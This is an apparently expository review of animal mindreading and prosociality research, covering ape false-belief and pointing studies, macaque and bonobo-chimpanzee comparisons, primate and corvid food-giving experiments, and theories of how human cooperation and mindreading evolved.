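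Because the figure and the stone had gone by the time the man returned, the apes could not have been looking at where they really were. But they might have been following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2019 by first letting apes examine a barrier up close. Some found that it was opaque, and others found that an identical-looking one was see-through. All the apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object from one box to another. The apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the person to search the box where the object had been. The others didn't, even though the film looked the same. The rule can explain this only if the apes worked out from their own experience what the person could see.

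This looks much like simulation, since the apes used their own experience to predict what somebody else would do. A theory-theorist could answer that they had simply learned a fact about the barrier. Neither reading helps much in deciding whether understanding others requires sharing their drives, because the apes had to share eyesight with the person in the film, not a feeling.

Eye tracking also works with apes that don't want to help or beat anyone, as long as they find the film interesting. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the 2016 films follow a design that psychologists had developed for infants too young to talk. Apes had repeatedly failed earlier false-belief tests in which they had to do something. However, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*,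 found that when apes helped a person struggling with a box, their choices depended on whether the person had a true or a false belief about its contents.

Apes can probably anticipate some actions that are based on false beliefs. There is less evidence for this than for their ability to track what others see, and most of it comes from a few linked research groups. It also concerns very simple beliefs about where objects are.

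### Whether apes read minds only to compete

Because chimpanzees did much better in competitive tasks than in cooperative ones, some researchers proposed that they read minds mainly to compete. One experiment seemed to support this. A person either pointed helpfully at the cup that covered some food or tried and failed to reach the cup, as though to take the food herself. Chimpanzees found the food after the failed reach but not after the helpful point. The arm movements were similar, but only the reach expressed a motive that chimpanzees often have.

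In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (2017), Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues objected that almost nobody had compared cooperation and competition in otherwise identical tasks. They built a clear box with four towers, each holding two food rewards. One ape chose a tower by pulling a rope, and a second ape then chose from the other side, where a barrier hid two of the towers. In the cooperative version, both apes got food if they chose the same tower, so the first ape did best to choose one its partner could see. In the competitive version, a partner that chose the same tower took everything, so the first ape did best to choose one behind the barrier.

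Eight chimpanzees and four bonobos each played 24 rounds of both versions. They made the right choice in 67.7% of cooperative rounds but only 44.1% of competitive ones, which is no better than guessing. This is the opposite of what the competition hypothesis predicts. A general preference for choosing in view of a partner could have produced the same pattern, but a follow-up test found no such preference. Grueneisen and colleagues suspect that the apes may have understood the cooperative version better, despite long training in both. They don't conclude that apes are better at cooperating, because many other experiments show skill in competition. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that apes can use what they know about seeing only against a rival.

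Grueneisen and colleagues observe that in all the successful tasks, an ape could assume its partner wanted the same thing it did. A chimpanzee hunting a monkey with others needs to know which monkey they can see, but it can assume they want to catch it. To understand a helpful pointing gesture, it would have to attribute a wish to inform, which chimpanzees rarely act on themselves. This is some of the best animal evidence that creatures misread motives they lack, and it resembles what simulation theory predicts about an agent without a drive for approval.

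However, chimpanzees that seldom inform one another also have few chances to learn what informing looks like, so they could be missing experience as much as a motive. Dogs do much better than chimpanzees at finding food from human signals, which Hare and colleagues attribute to dogs' different evolutionary history and upbringing. Apes raised among people also differ from other apes. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* collects reports of such apes pointing in reply to questions, including a chimpanzee called Gua who pointed to her nose when asked where it was. Growing up with people hardly gives an ape new innate drives, so if it changes what the ape understands about pointing, the missing drive can't be the whole explanation.

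### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

Researchers also used pointing to test whether apes adjust their communication to what a partner knows. Crockford, Wittig and colleagues had already found evidence of this in the wild. In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, they found that chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when nearby group members were unaware of it. But a chimpanzee near a snake is agitated, and its companions may behave differently depending on whether they have noticed the snake.

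In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) removed both complications. They tested three males, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, at a research centre in Iowa. Each sat across a table from a human partner while a second person hid a treat under one of three cups. On some trials the partner watched through a window in a barrier, and on others a solid barrier blocked his view. Once the barrier was gone, the partner always waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where the treat was. If he then found it, the bonobo got to eat it.

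Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. Kowatek's *Bonobos can tell when they know something you don’t* reports that, on average, the bonobos pointed in about 20% more trials, and about 1.5 seconds sooner, when the partner hadn't seen the treat being hidden. They usually pointed at the right cup, so they kept track of both where the treat was and what the partner had missed. In a control test, Nyota pointed far less when nobody was sitting opposite, which suggests that he wasn't just reaching for the food.

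Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the task wasn't new to the animals, as Dennett had required. Before the test, the bonobos had gone through dozens of practice trials in which the partner watched the hiding and then handed over the treat whether they pointed or not. Trials with the window looked much like practice, so the bonobos may have just continued not to point. On trials with the solid barrier, a bonobo that kept still got the treat only when the partner guessed correctly, about one time in three. It could therefore have learned when pointing helped without thinking about what the partner knew. In an earlier study with a new task and a much larger sample, Tauzin and colleagues found that apes changed how they pointed but not according to what their partner knew, whereas human infants did adjust to their partner's knowledge.

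Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos' pointing changed over the course of the test, which counts against learning during it but doesn't rule out habits from practice. They argue that the partners in the earlier study gave the apes too little reason to think about what the partners knew. In ordinary pointing tasks the human nearly always knows where the food is, and an ape only has to point clearly. A version with a solid barrier placed to one side, where it blocked nobody's view, would help to settle the matter, much as the transparent barrier did for the chimpanzees. If the bonobos pointed more whenever they saw a solid barrier, Tauzin would be right.

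Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos meant to influence the partner but doubt that they represented his ignorance. They imagine a prisoner in a witch's dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window. The key is lying outside, and the prisoner will bang on the window and point at it despite having no idea what the stranger knows. A bonobo could likewise point because it had no idea what its partner would do. To show that it understood ignorance, it would have to expect something specific of an ignorant person. For example, it might expect him to look for information, or be surprised if he picked the right one of 50 hiding places on his first try.

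In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye suggest that the bonobos may have predicted that the partner probably wouldn't find the treat. They think this fits better with the false-belief studies, but concede that their experiment alone can't exclude the other reading, and they endorse the proposed tests. The question seems best left open for now. Under either reading, the bonobos distinguished a partner who knew from one who didn't and acted on the difference, which we would not expect under a strictly competitive account of ape mindreading.

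But they may not have wanted to help him. The treat was for them, so a bonobo pointing only to get it would have behaved the same way. The three were also raised in human surroundings. Zanna Clay of Durham University, whom Kowatek quotes, warns that such apes may not represent all bonobos, though she accepts they show that bonobos have the capacity.

Kanzi, a bonobo, had learned to communicate with symbols and responded to spoken English. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, Carvajal and Krupenye (2025) had two caregivers hide behind two of three barriers, then showed him a photograph of one of them. He pointed to the right barrier in 35 of 60 trials, where guessing would have given about 20. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Krupenye reported that he could also keep track of pretend objects. An experimenter put pretend grapes in two jars and then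 pretended to empty one. According to National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, Kanzi pointed to the jar that still held a pretend grape in 69% of trials. When he could choose between a cup of real juice and an empty one, he routinely took the juice, so he hadn't mistaken pretence for fact. Keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one is one of the abilities an ape would need to represent a false belief. But nobody in this game believed the grape was there, so the result is only indirect evidence about mindreading.

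### Missing motives and missing understanding

When an ape fails one of these tests, it may not understand what its partner knows, or it may understand and have no reason to act on it. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the 2001 experiment with two pieces of fruit, where subordinates were as likely to take the piece the dominant had seen as the one it hadn't. They may have lost track of what the dominant knew. But Hare and colleagues noticed that many dominants had stopped relying on what they had seen and instead, in 34% of trials, followed the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. That gave subordinates less reason to choose by what the dominant had seen, and there was food behind both bags anyway. Hare and colleagues also allow that remembering two hiding places may have been too much for the animals.

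Small changes in the incentives can have large effects. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found that whether subordinates preferred the hidden food depended on the space in which they competed, and suggested that the space affected how intense the competition was. Karg et al. (2015) gave chimpanzees experience of objects that looked equally opaque, though some could be seen through up close. The chimpanzees used this experience to judge what a human competitor could see, but not when they only had to follow a person's gaze.

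Nyota shows the same problem in a single animal. He pointed at cups for Townrow, but Carvajal and Krupenye gave up training him for their study of hidden caregivers because he never began pointing at people, even those in plain view. Anyone who knew him only from that study might have concluded that he couldn't point for a human at all.

Grueneisen and colleagues' work with children offers a rare check, because children can explain themselves. In their study, 48 four-year-olds played the tower game, half cooperating with a puppet and half competing against it. The competitors chose correctly in 70.8% of rounds and the cooperators in 52.8%, which is about chance. But when an experimenter asked afterwards where it had been easier to win marbles, the cooperators gave better answers than the competitors. The cooperators may have known that choosing in view of the puppet would win, but hidden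 their choice because it was more fun.

An ape may fail a mindreading task because it doesn't understand what others know or because it isn't motivated to do the task, and researchers can't ask it which. A failure is therefore informative mainly when the same ape, working for the same reward, passes a version of the task that doesn't require mindreading. Most early cooperative tests lacked this comparison, so they are poor evidence that apes without human motives can't understand what others know.

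## Whether mindreading and social drives vary together across species

Chimpanzees can track what a rival has seen, although they seldom help one another unprompted. If this sort of mindreading still depends partly on friendly motives, species with more of those motives should be better at it. Several research groups have looked for this pattern by giving different species the same tests.

Researchers have measured two kinds of friendliness, and one can occur without the other. Tolerance is putting up with others at close quarters, especially around food. Proactive prosociality is benefiting others unprompted, with no immediate gain to oneself. For example, a commuter may share a bench with strangers every day but never offer them any of his lunch.

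### Two species of macaque

Barbary and rhesus macaques are close relatives with similar bodies and brains, and both live in large mixed-sex groups. Rhesus macaques have a steeper dominance hierarchy and fight more fiercely, while Barbary macaques spend more of their time on friendly contact. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 Barbary macaques at a monkey park in Stoke-on-Trent with 60 rhesus macaques at a field station in Puerto Rico. If mindreading evolved mainly for cooperation, the more tolerant Barbary macaques should be better at it, and if it evolved mainly for competition, the rhesus macaques should be.

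The monkeys roamed freely, and an experimenter performed each test two or three metres from a sitting monkey. In the gaze-following task, she looked up, or down as a control, while a colleague filmed the monkey to see whether it looked up too. In the knowledge task, she watched a piece of fruit move into one of two boxes, then reached into either that box or the empty one. In the goal task, she reached for one of two objects. The objects then switched places, and she reached for either the same object in its new position or the other object in the old position. A monkey that expects people to act on what they know and want should look longer when the experimenter reaches into the empty box or for the other object.

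The experimenter neither competed with the monkeys nor tried to help them, so a monkey could pass without wanting to outwit or assist anyone. This makes failures much easier to interpret than in the ape experiments, where an animal may understand its partner but have no reason to act on that understanding.

| Result | Barbary macaques | Rhesus macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Passed gaze-following | 50.0% | 40.0% |
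| Passed the knowledge task | 77.2% | 62.7% |
| Passed the goal task | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| Passed all three | 35.3% | 11.9% |
| Approached a strange toy | 7.5% | 40.7% |

Across both species, the monkeys looked up in 37.5% of trials when the experimenter looked up and in 14% when she looked down. They watched for an average of 4.0 seconds when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the correct one. The goal task gave a weaker result, 3.0 seconds against 2.8, which was reliable only when the analysis pooled both species and corrected for the monkeys' greater interest in one pair of objects. The trial-by-trial analysis did not show either species distinguishing the two conditions better than the other in any of the three tasks.

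The gap in passing all three tasks looks much larger, at 12 of 34 Barbary macaques against 7 of 59 rhesus macaques. But a monkey passed a task if it scored above zero, so one that understood nothing would still have had about an even chance of passing each of the knowledge and goal tasks. Scores on the three tasks also hardly correlated, so it is doubtful that passing all of them reflects a single skill. If the tasks were independent, multiplying the separate pass rates would give about 25% for Barbary macaques and 15% for rhesus macaques. Much of the gap therefore comes from combining small differences on the separate tasks, and the rest from about five monkeys. Schwob and colleagues also calculated a combined score for each animal, which did not differ between the species. Barbary macaques did have higher average scores on the goal task, so if either species is better, it is probably the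 tolerant one, but only slightly.

Fewer monkeys passed the gaze-following task than either of the other tasks, although human infants follow gaze months before they understand goals. Schwob and colleagues suggest that animals may acquire some human abilities by a different route. That would matter a good deal for an agent that has to learn about people without growing up as one. However, the scoring may explain part of the low pass rate for gaze-following. A monkey that never looked up scored zero and failed, whereas the other tasks compared two looking times, which are seldom exactly equal.

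The species differed in boldness. Similar proportions of each species approached a box that seemed to contain food, but rhesus macaques were over five times as likely to go on to approach a toy they had never seen. Bolder monkeys did no better or worse on the social tasks than shy ones.

However, boldness towards a toy is not a measure of the motive to help. Schwob and colleagues took the difference in tolerance from earlier research and did not measure how tolerant or helpful each monkey was. They tested only males, always with a human demonstrator, and did not test understanding of false beliefs because macaques have shown no sign of it. Within those limits, the despotic species was about as reliable as the more tolerant one in expecting a person to act on what she knew. An earlier comparison by Arre, Stumph and Santos also found no difference between more and less tolerant macaques in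 understanding what others perceive.

### Bonobos and chimpanzees

A similar comparison of apes had a different result. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave 16 tasks to 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees, all orphans of the bushmeat trade living in African sanctuaries. They expected bonobos, which they describe as shyer and more tolerant, to do better at theory of mind, partly because shy children do. On the two theory-of-mind tasks, following an experimenter's gaze and working out what she was trying to do, female bonobos scored 51% and males 54%, compared with 40% and 41% for the chimpanzees. The difference remained when the analysis included only the 34 chimpanzees that best matched the bonobos in age and sex. Chimpanzees, which use many more tools in the wild, did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes.

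Other results from the same apes fit the idea less well. The two species did equally well on communication tasks, which included using an experimenter's cues to find hidden food. More cooperative motives should have helped there too, since chimpanzees' trouble with such cues is a main reason for thinking that apes misread motives they lack. In the full sample, theory-of-mind scores also fell with age, which is odd if the scores measure an understanding that grows with experience.

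Bonobos may simply pay more attention to faces. Kano, Hirata and Call (2015), in *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan*, tracked the eyes of 14 bonobos and 20 chimpanzees as they looked at 90 photographs of apes for three seconds each. In close-ups of faces, bonobos looked at the eyes for about 0.95 seconds and chimpanzees for about 0.66. In whole-body photographs, bonobos looked longer at the face, and chimpanzees looked longer at the genitals and at any food, tool or toy the ape was handling. These viewing times were enough to identify the species of 85% of the animals.

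An ape that isn't watching the experimenter's face can't follow her gaze, so Kano and colleagues think this difference may partly explain the bonobos' higher scores. It may also partly explain the chimpanzees' success with tools. Motive and mindreading would still be linked, because an interest in faces is probably part of what makes bonobos sociable. But the motive would help by directing the animal's attention to useful information, and something else might direct it there too. For example, a chimpanzee that earned grapes for watching people's eyes might score as high as the bonobos.

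It is also uncertain whether bonobos are more tolerant than chimpanzees. In 2007 Brian Hare and colleagues found that pairs of bonobos fed side by side more often than pairs of chimpanzees, and cooperated more when one animal could easily have taken all the food. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the experiment at Leipzig Zoo with 11 pairs of bonobos and 89 pairs of chimpanzees. The bonobos again cooperated more when the food was in a single dish, but the two species fed together about equally often. Among earlier studies that compared the species directly, Nolte and colleagues count four that found bonobos more cooperative or prosocial, four that found chimpanzees more tolerant or prosocial, and three that found no prosocial behaviour in either.

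### What two species can show

Even if bonobos were clearly more tolerant than chimpanzees and better at mindreading, this would be weak evidence that one trait had led to the other. Since their ancestors separated one or two million years ago, the two species have also come to differ in tool use, shyness, aggression and eye contact, among other things, and any of these differences could have affected their scores. When two species differ in two traits, the traits line up either as a theory predicts or the opposite way, so even a false theory has an even chance of looking right. Testing 106 chimpanzees gives a good estimate of what chimpanzees can do, but the comparison still covers only one evolutionary split.

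The macaque comparison has a similar weakness as evidence about evolution, because both species may have inherited their abilities from a tolerant common ancestor and kept them for different reasons. It is more useful as evidence that some mindreading can exist without social tolerance. Whatever their ancestor was like, rhesus macaques today have a strict hierarchy and some grasp of what others know.

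To learn what drives the evolution of a trait, researchers need many species in which it has evolved independently. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* recommends looking beyond primates and comparing both closely related species with different ways of life and distantly related species with similar ones. Cooperative hunting, for example, is so rare among primates that researchers can learn little about its effects by studying primates alone.

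### Which primates give food away

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, compared 24 groups from 15 species, the broadest primate comparison of this kind. They fixed a sliding board with food on it to the outside of each group's enclosure. One animal could pull the board within reach of the others but could not get any of the food itself, and if it let go, the board rolled away. The researchers counted how often food reached another group member in the last two test sessions. They included only deliveries by animals whose behaviour in control tests suggested they understood what pulling did.

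The best predictor of giving was allomaternal care, meaning care of the young by group members other than the mother. Burkart and colleagues compared explanations using a standard score that improves with fit and worsens with complexity. A gap of more than about ten points is usually decisive. Among nonhuman primates, the next best explanation, bonds between mates, was 16 points behind. Tolerance was 18.4 points behind, brain size 19.9 and cooperative hunting 23.6. Tolerance had a weak positive effect by itself, but no positive effect when the model also included allomaternal care.

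The model in the 15-species study included brain size because some researchers had proposed that generosity requires advanced cognition, especially theory of mind. If so, species with bigger brains should have given more, but they gave slightly less. However, brain size is a very rough stand-in for mindreading, as Schwob and colleagues also point out, so the study barely measured mindreading, although it measured generosity directly.

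Burkart and colleagues added three groups of children aged four to seven, whose giving was close to what the nonhuman pattern predicted. They take this as support for a cooperative breeding account of human origins. But apart from humans, the only cooperative breeders in the sample were marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys from one family. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, note that these monkeys and humans could have become generous for different reasons. Burkart and colleagues' analysis allowed for how closely the species are related, but a statistical correction cannot make up for having so few independent cases.

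Differences within one species offer some further support. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, analysed 49 common marmosets from 11 families. Families with more adult female helpers gave less food in the board test. Male helpers gave more if they had experience of rearing infants, while female helpers tended, if anything, to give less. This fits behaviour in the wild, where female helpers are more ambivalent carers because they may try to breed themselves. Burkart allows that the results could also mean breeding strategy matters more than care itself.

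### Chimpanzees' choices

Chimpanzees seldom delivered food in the board test, and they had also seemed indifferent to one another in earlier experiments. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2014) describes a choice game that Joan Silk and colleagues published in 2005. A chimpanzee could choose to feed only itself or to feed both itself and a familiar group member, and it received the same amount of food either way. None of the chimpanzees chose the generous option more often when a partner was present than when the other side was empty. Several later experiments with visible food had the same result.

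Burkart and Rueth (2013), in *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, gave a version of this game to 31 children aged two to five, without instructions about sharing. The children failed as well. They chose the generous tray only about seven percentage points more often when another child was present, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the tray held food only for the other child, that child's presence made them pull it 30 points more often. Apparently the children did want to give, but their own Smartie distracted them in the first game. They failed to watch the other child collect the reward 43.5% of the time in the first game and 13% in the second.

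Chimpanzees may also have failed because their own food distracted them, but that can't be the whole explanation. Burkart and Rueth list another experiment in which the chimpanzee got nothing whichever option it chose, and it still did not favour its partner. House and colleagues gave chimpanzees a handle that could feed other members of their group. The chimpanzees pulled it in 15% of trials when this fed another animal, compared with 5% when there was no food and 7% when food was visible but out of everyone's reach. They responded to the benefit to others, but not often, and they pulled nearly every time there was food for themselves.

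Chimpanzees have looked more generous in other experiments, where they unlocked doors for one another and handed over tools that a partner needed. They also favoured the generous option in a game where they exchanged tokens with an experimenter and couldn't see the food. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, six chimpanzees used a touch screen to choose who got food while their mother or offspring sat with them. When they could feed both animals, only themselves or only the other, they fed both in 79% of choices. When they could feed only one, they preferred to feed themselves.

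*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports a similar condition on chimpanzees' generosity. In one modified choice game, seven-year-old children were generous only when they got the better reward themselves, and chimpanzees behaved much the same way. Both gave more after a partner had been generous to them. Five-year-olds made no generous choices. It is therefore too strong to call chimpanzees indifferent. They sometimes help a partner in difficulty and may share when they lose nothing by it, but they seldom start giving when they gain nothing from it.

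### Generous monkeys with limited mindreading

Common marmosets show nearly the opposite pattern to chimpanzees. In food-sharing tests, captive marmosets may give the young up to 80% of the food they obtain. A marmoset often holds out an insect, gives a special call and waits for an infant to come and take it. In experiments, marmosets have also given food to adults when they had nothing to gain themselves. But Burkart and Rueth report that marmosets have failed tests of visual perspective-taking, which chimpanzees pass.

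Burkart and van Schaik (2020), in *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, collect evidence that marmosets adjust this generosity to circumstances, so it is not just a reflex that infants trigger. Marmosets share more if the food is new to the infant, or if they have seen the infant fail to get it out of a puzzle box. They call more about food when others are within earshot but out of sight. In the board test, a marmoset held the board until another animal had taken the food, then let go. In a game with two compartments, if the partner ignored a reward, generous marmosets turned to look at or for it.

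Burkart and van Schaik conclude that marmosets aim to get food to others and see one another as having aims. So they have some mindreading. But a marmoset could do this by noticing what an infant fails to do and where its companions are, without working out what the world looks like to them. Marmosets seem to want to feed others while knowing fairly little about their minds.

Burkart and Rueth concluded that abilities related to theory of mind are not linked to success in prosocial games across nonhuman primates. Their reason was that capuchins and marmosets gave the most reliable evidence of generosity, but chimpanzees were better at taking another's visual perspective and recognising themselves in mirrors. They also gave 30 of the children four short tests about other people's desires, knowledge and beliefs. Among the 24 with usable results on all four, children who did better were no more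 generous, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a strong relationship.

The conclusion about species rests on a reading of earlier experiments, not a statistical test, and some species' results differ between experiments. Burkart and Rueth count tamarins among the generous monkeys, but the four results they list for cotton-top tamarins are all negative. In the later board test, cotton-top tamarins gave even more readily than marmosets. Capuchins had been generous in several choice games, but delivered so little food in the board test that Burkart and colleagues could not analyse who gave to whom. Mirror self-recognition is also doubtful evidence that an animal understands others. The comparison can't rule out a modest correlation across many species, but it better supports the narrower claim that a primate can be generous with little perspective-taking, or good at perspective-taking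 while giving little.

### Crows, jays and magpies

Corvids, the family that includes crows, jays and magpies, can be used to check the findings from primates. Cooperative breeding has appeared in several branches of the family, and corvids have neuron counts similar to those of many primates. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the board test for 72 birds from eight species in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). A bird that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of its companions, but couldn't reach the food itself. It had to stay on the perch until another bird took the food.

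Azure-winged magpies, which breed cooperatively, delivered food in 98% of trials in one group and 64% in another. Carrion crows, the other cooperative breeders in the sample, did so in 57% of trials, ravens in 21%, rooks in 2% and Siberian jays in none. Cooperative breeding predicted giving among females, but among males the better predictor was whether the species nested in colonies.

These results support a link between shared care and generosity, at least in females, but some of the evidence is weak. One group of three New Caledonian crows delivered food in 70% of trials and another group of two delivered none, so two groups of one species differed almost as much as the species did from each other. When Horn and colleagues left out jackdaws, the analysis of both sexes together no longer gave a reliable result. How evenly a group shared access to food was also not clearly related to how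 much its members gave, which is another reason to treat tolerance and generosity separately.

The experiment did not test what the birds knew about one another's minds, so it can't show whether mindreading and generosity go together in corvids. But corvids are known for their intelligence, and members of the family ranged from giving almost every time to never giving, so general intelligence is evidently not enough to make a species generous.

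### Placing the species

The table below sorts the better-studied primates by whether they track what others see or know and whether they readily give food unprompted. The notes in brackets show how certain each placement is.

| | Readily gives food unprompted | Seldom gives food unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks what others see or know | Humans (both firm) | Chimpanzees (mindreading firm, low giving fairly firm); bonobos (mindreading fairly firm, giving contested); rhesus macaques (mindreading fairly firm, low giving a guess from related species) |
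| Fails tests of visual perspective-taking | Common marmosets (giving firm, weak mindreading tentative) | Capuchins (giving contested, weak mindreading tentative) |

Bonobos are hard to classify. They will open a door so that another bonobo can eat with them, but according to *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, they have not actively shared food in the choice games used with chimpanzees. Burkart and colleagues did not test rhesus macaques but tested two related species. Lion-tailed macaques delivered no food in the sessions that counted, and Japanese macaques delivered it seven times. The table omits Barbary macaques because guessing from related species would be riskier for a species chosen for its unusual friendliness.

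The chimpanzee entry is the most relevant to whether understanding others requires sharing their motives. Even if the more favourable experiments are right, chimpanzees give much less readily than marmosets but do better at perspective-taking. A strong drive to benefit others is therefore not necessary for tracking what they see and know. But chimpanzees share hunger, fear and rivalry with the animals whose behaviour they predict, so their case doesn't show whether mindreading is possible without those shared drives.

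The marmoset entry is more likely to change, because the evidence for weak mindreading comes from failed tests, and marmosets may have failed only because the tasks didn't interest them. A fairer test might use something marmosets plainly care about. For example, an adult could choose which of two insects to uncover when a hungry infant can see only one of them from where it sits.

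## How mindreading and cooperative motives arose in human evolution

Humans work out what others know, a form of mindreading, and readily give to others unprompted. Chimpanzees are fairly good at working out what others know, and marmosets give unprompted fairly readily, so each trait can evolve without much of the other. Researchers disagree about how the two came together in the human lineage. If human mindreading grew out of cooperative motives, an agent without those motives might lack something it needs to understand people. The motives look less essential to understanding people if mindreading came first, or if people mostly learn it from one another.

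Because fossils don't show what early humans thought about each other's beliefs, the five main accounts rely mostly on evidence from living apes, monkeys and children. They also use some bones and teeth that show how fast human ancestors grew up.

### Rivals within the group

Apes in the wild seldom seem to need the intelligence they show in laboratories. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools, but they mostly learn to use them by copying others or by trial and error. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) concluded that the hardest problems a primate faces are the other members of its group. He compared dealing with them to playing chess, because a rival keeps changing its tactics, whereas a chimpanzee that has learned to fish for termites can do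 it the same way every day. If animals that outwit their companions leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last.

Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne looked for evidence of mindreading in tactical deception, in which an animal uses an ordinary action in an unusual context and a familiar companion misreads it. For *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988), they wrote to 115 primatologists and assembled 75 records. In one, a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock. There she began to groom a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. From where he lay, the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male. Whiten and Byrne argue that she was adjusting her position to what the leader could see, because moving until she couldn't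 see him would have put her somewhere else. In a larger catalogue, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, the records that implied an understanding of others' intentions came mainly from great apes. The catalogue contained no records of deception by lemurs and their close relatives.

Most of these records describe something one person saw once. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, thinks animals could have learned most of their deceptions from lucky coincidences, much as Nishida's juvenile chimpanzee may have learned that screaming got him milk.

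Byrne also finds that social complexity, as researchers usually measure it, doesn't predict which species read minds. Great apes don't live in larger groups than many monkeys, and most crows and parrots live in pairs. Apes stand out for their skill at handling food and tools. Byrne suggests that they learn these skills by breaking actions they watch into parts, and that the same ability lets them follow social behaviour and pass non-verbal mindreading tests. If so, some mindreading began as a by-product of learning to prepare food and needed no particular social motive. But Byrne warns against fitting hypotheses to known facts, and that warning applies to this hypothesis too.

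Neither Humphrey nor Byrne thinks primates are purely selfish. Humphrey notes that social animals, unlike chess players, partly adopt their partners' goals, which he calls sympathy. Byrne counts friendship and making up after fights among the skills that group life demands. Still, on this account, mindreading arose among rivals and allies long before humans existed, and distinctively human motives played no special part in its origin.

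### Foraging with a partner

Michael Tomasello agrees that apes' mindreading serves them mostly in competition, but thinks that cooperation later transformed it. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) argue in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* that this probably began about two million years ago and was well established by 400,000 years ago, as early humans came to depend on partners for food. People avoided partners who had kept all the meat last time, so selection favoured individuals who wanted to share and cared what their partners thought of them. In a second step, from about 150,000 years ago, groups grew so large that members had to cooperate with strangers, and they developed shared conventions and norms.

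Tomasello calls the resulting skills and motives shared intentionality, and believes they changed how people think about minds. Peters (2015), in *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, explains the change with the task that apes usually fail, in which someone points at a bucket with food hidden in it. One-year-old children find the food. On Tomasello's interpretation, the child infers that the adult *intends* her to *know* the food is there. She is thinking about the adult's thought about her own mind, which psychologists call recursive mindreading. On his account, ape-level mindreading came first, then cooperative motives, then recursive mindreading.

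Peters doubts that the child needs recursive mindreading. A one-year-old probably has no concept of knowledge yet. She might assume that adults help with whatever she is doing, and treat the adult as a machine that shows her where things are. If so, apes might fail because they don't expect help, and early humans could have cooperated for a long time without recursive mindreading.

But the idea that infants treat adults as machines doesn't explain everything that infants do. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes a study in which an infant asked for a toy horse. The adult pretended to think the infant wanted the cow and held up the horse, saying the infant could have only that. Infants often repeated the request even though they were already getting the horse, apparently because they wanted the adult to understand them as well as to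 hand over the toy. In a roughly comparable study, chimpanzees and bonobos reacted the same way whether a person looked at the wrong object or looked at the right one and did nothing.

### Experiments on helping and informing

*Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* (Tomasello, 2023) reviews several experiments that help separate what apes understand about a partner's needs from how much they care.

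In the first study, an experimenter needed a hidden tool, and the child or ape watching could point to it. She used the tool sometimes to get a reward for the one who pointed and sometimes to get one for herself. Children pointed reliably in both cases, but chimpanzees did so only when they would get the reward themselves. This looks like a difference in motivation. The chimpanzees evidently knew where the tool was and how to tell a person about it, because they did so when the reward was theirs.

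In the second study, researchers measured the pupils, which widen with arousal, of children who saw an adult in need of help. The children's pupils returned to normal equally whether they or somebody else helped the adult. Chimpanzees watching another chimpanzee in need calmed down more if they helped than if a third party did. Tomasello concludes that the children wanted the person to be helped, while the chimpanzees at least partly wanted credit for helping. This also suggests a difference in motivation, since the chimpanzees' reaction depended on who helped. However, pupil size doesn't show why an animal is aroused. A chimpanzee might have stayed aroused because it had wanted to do the job itself, with no thought of credit.

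The third experiment is harder to classify. Chimpanzees fetched the tool that another chimpanzee was reaching for, even when they knew it didn't work. In the same situation, three-year-olds brought an adult the tool she needed instead. Tomasello again explains the difference by motive. If chimpanzees help in order to make friends, they should give others what they ask for, whereas someone who cares about another's welfare will sometimes overrule a request. But a chimpanzee that never considered why its partner wanted a tool would also fetch the useless one. In the helping task with the box, apes responded to what a person believed, so they can sometimes look past the immediate action, though the tool experiment can't show whether the chimpanzees did so.

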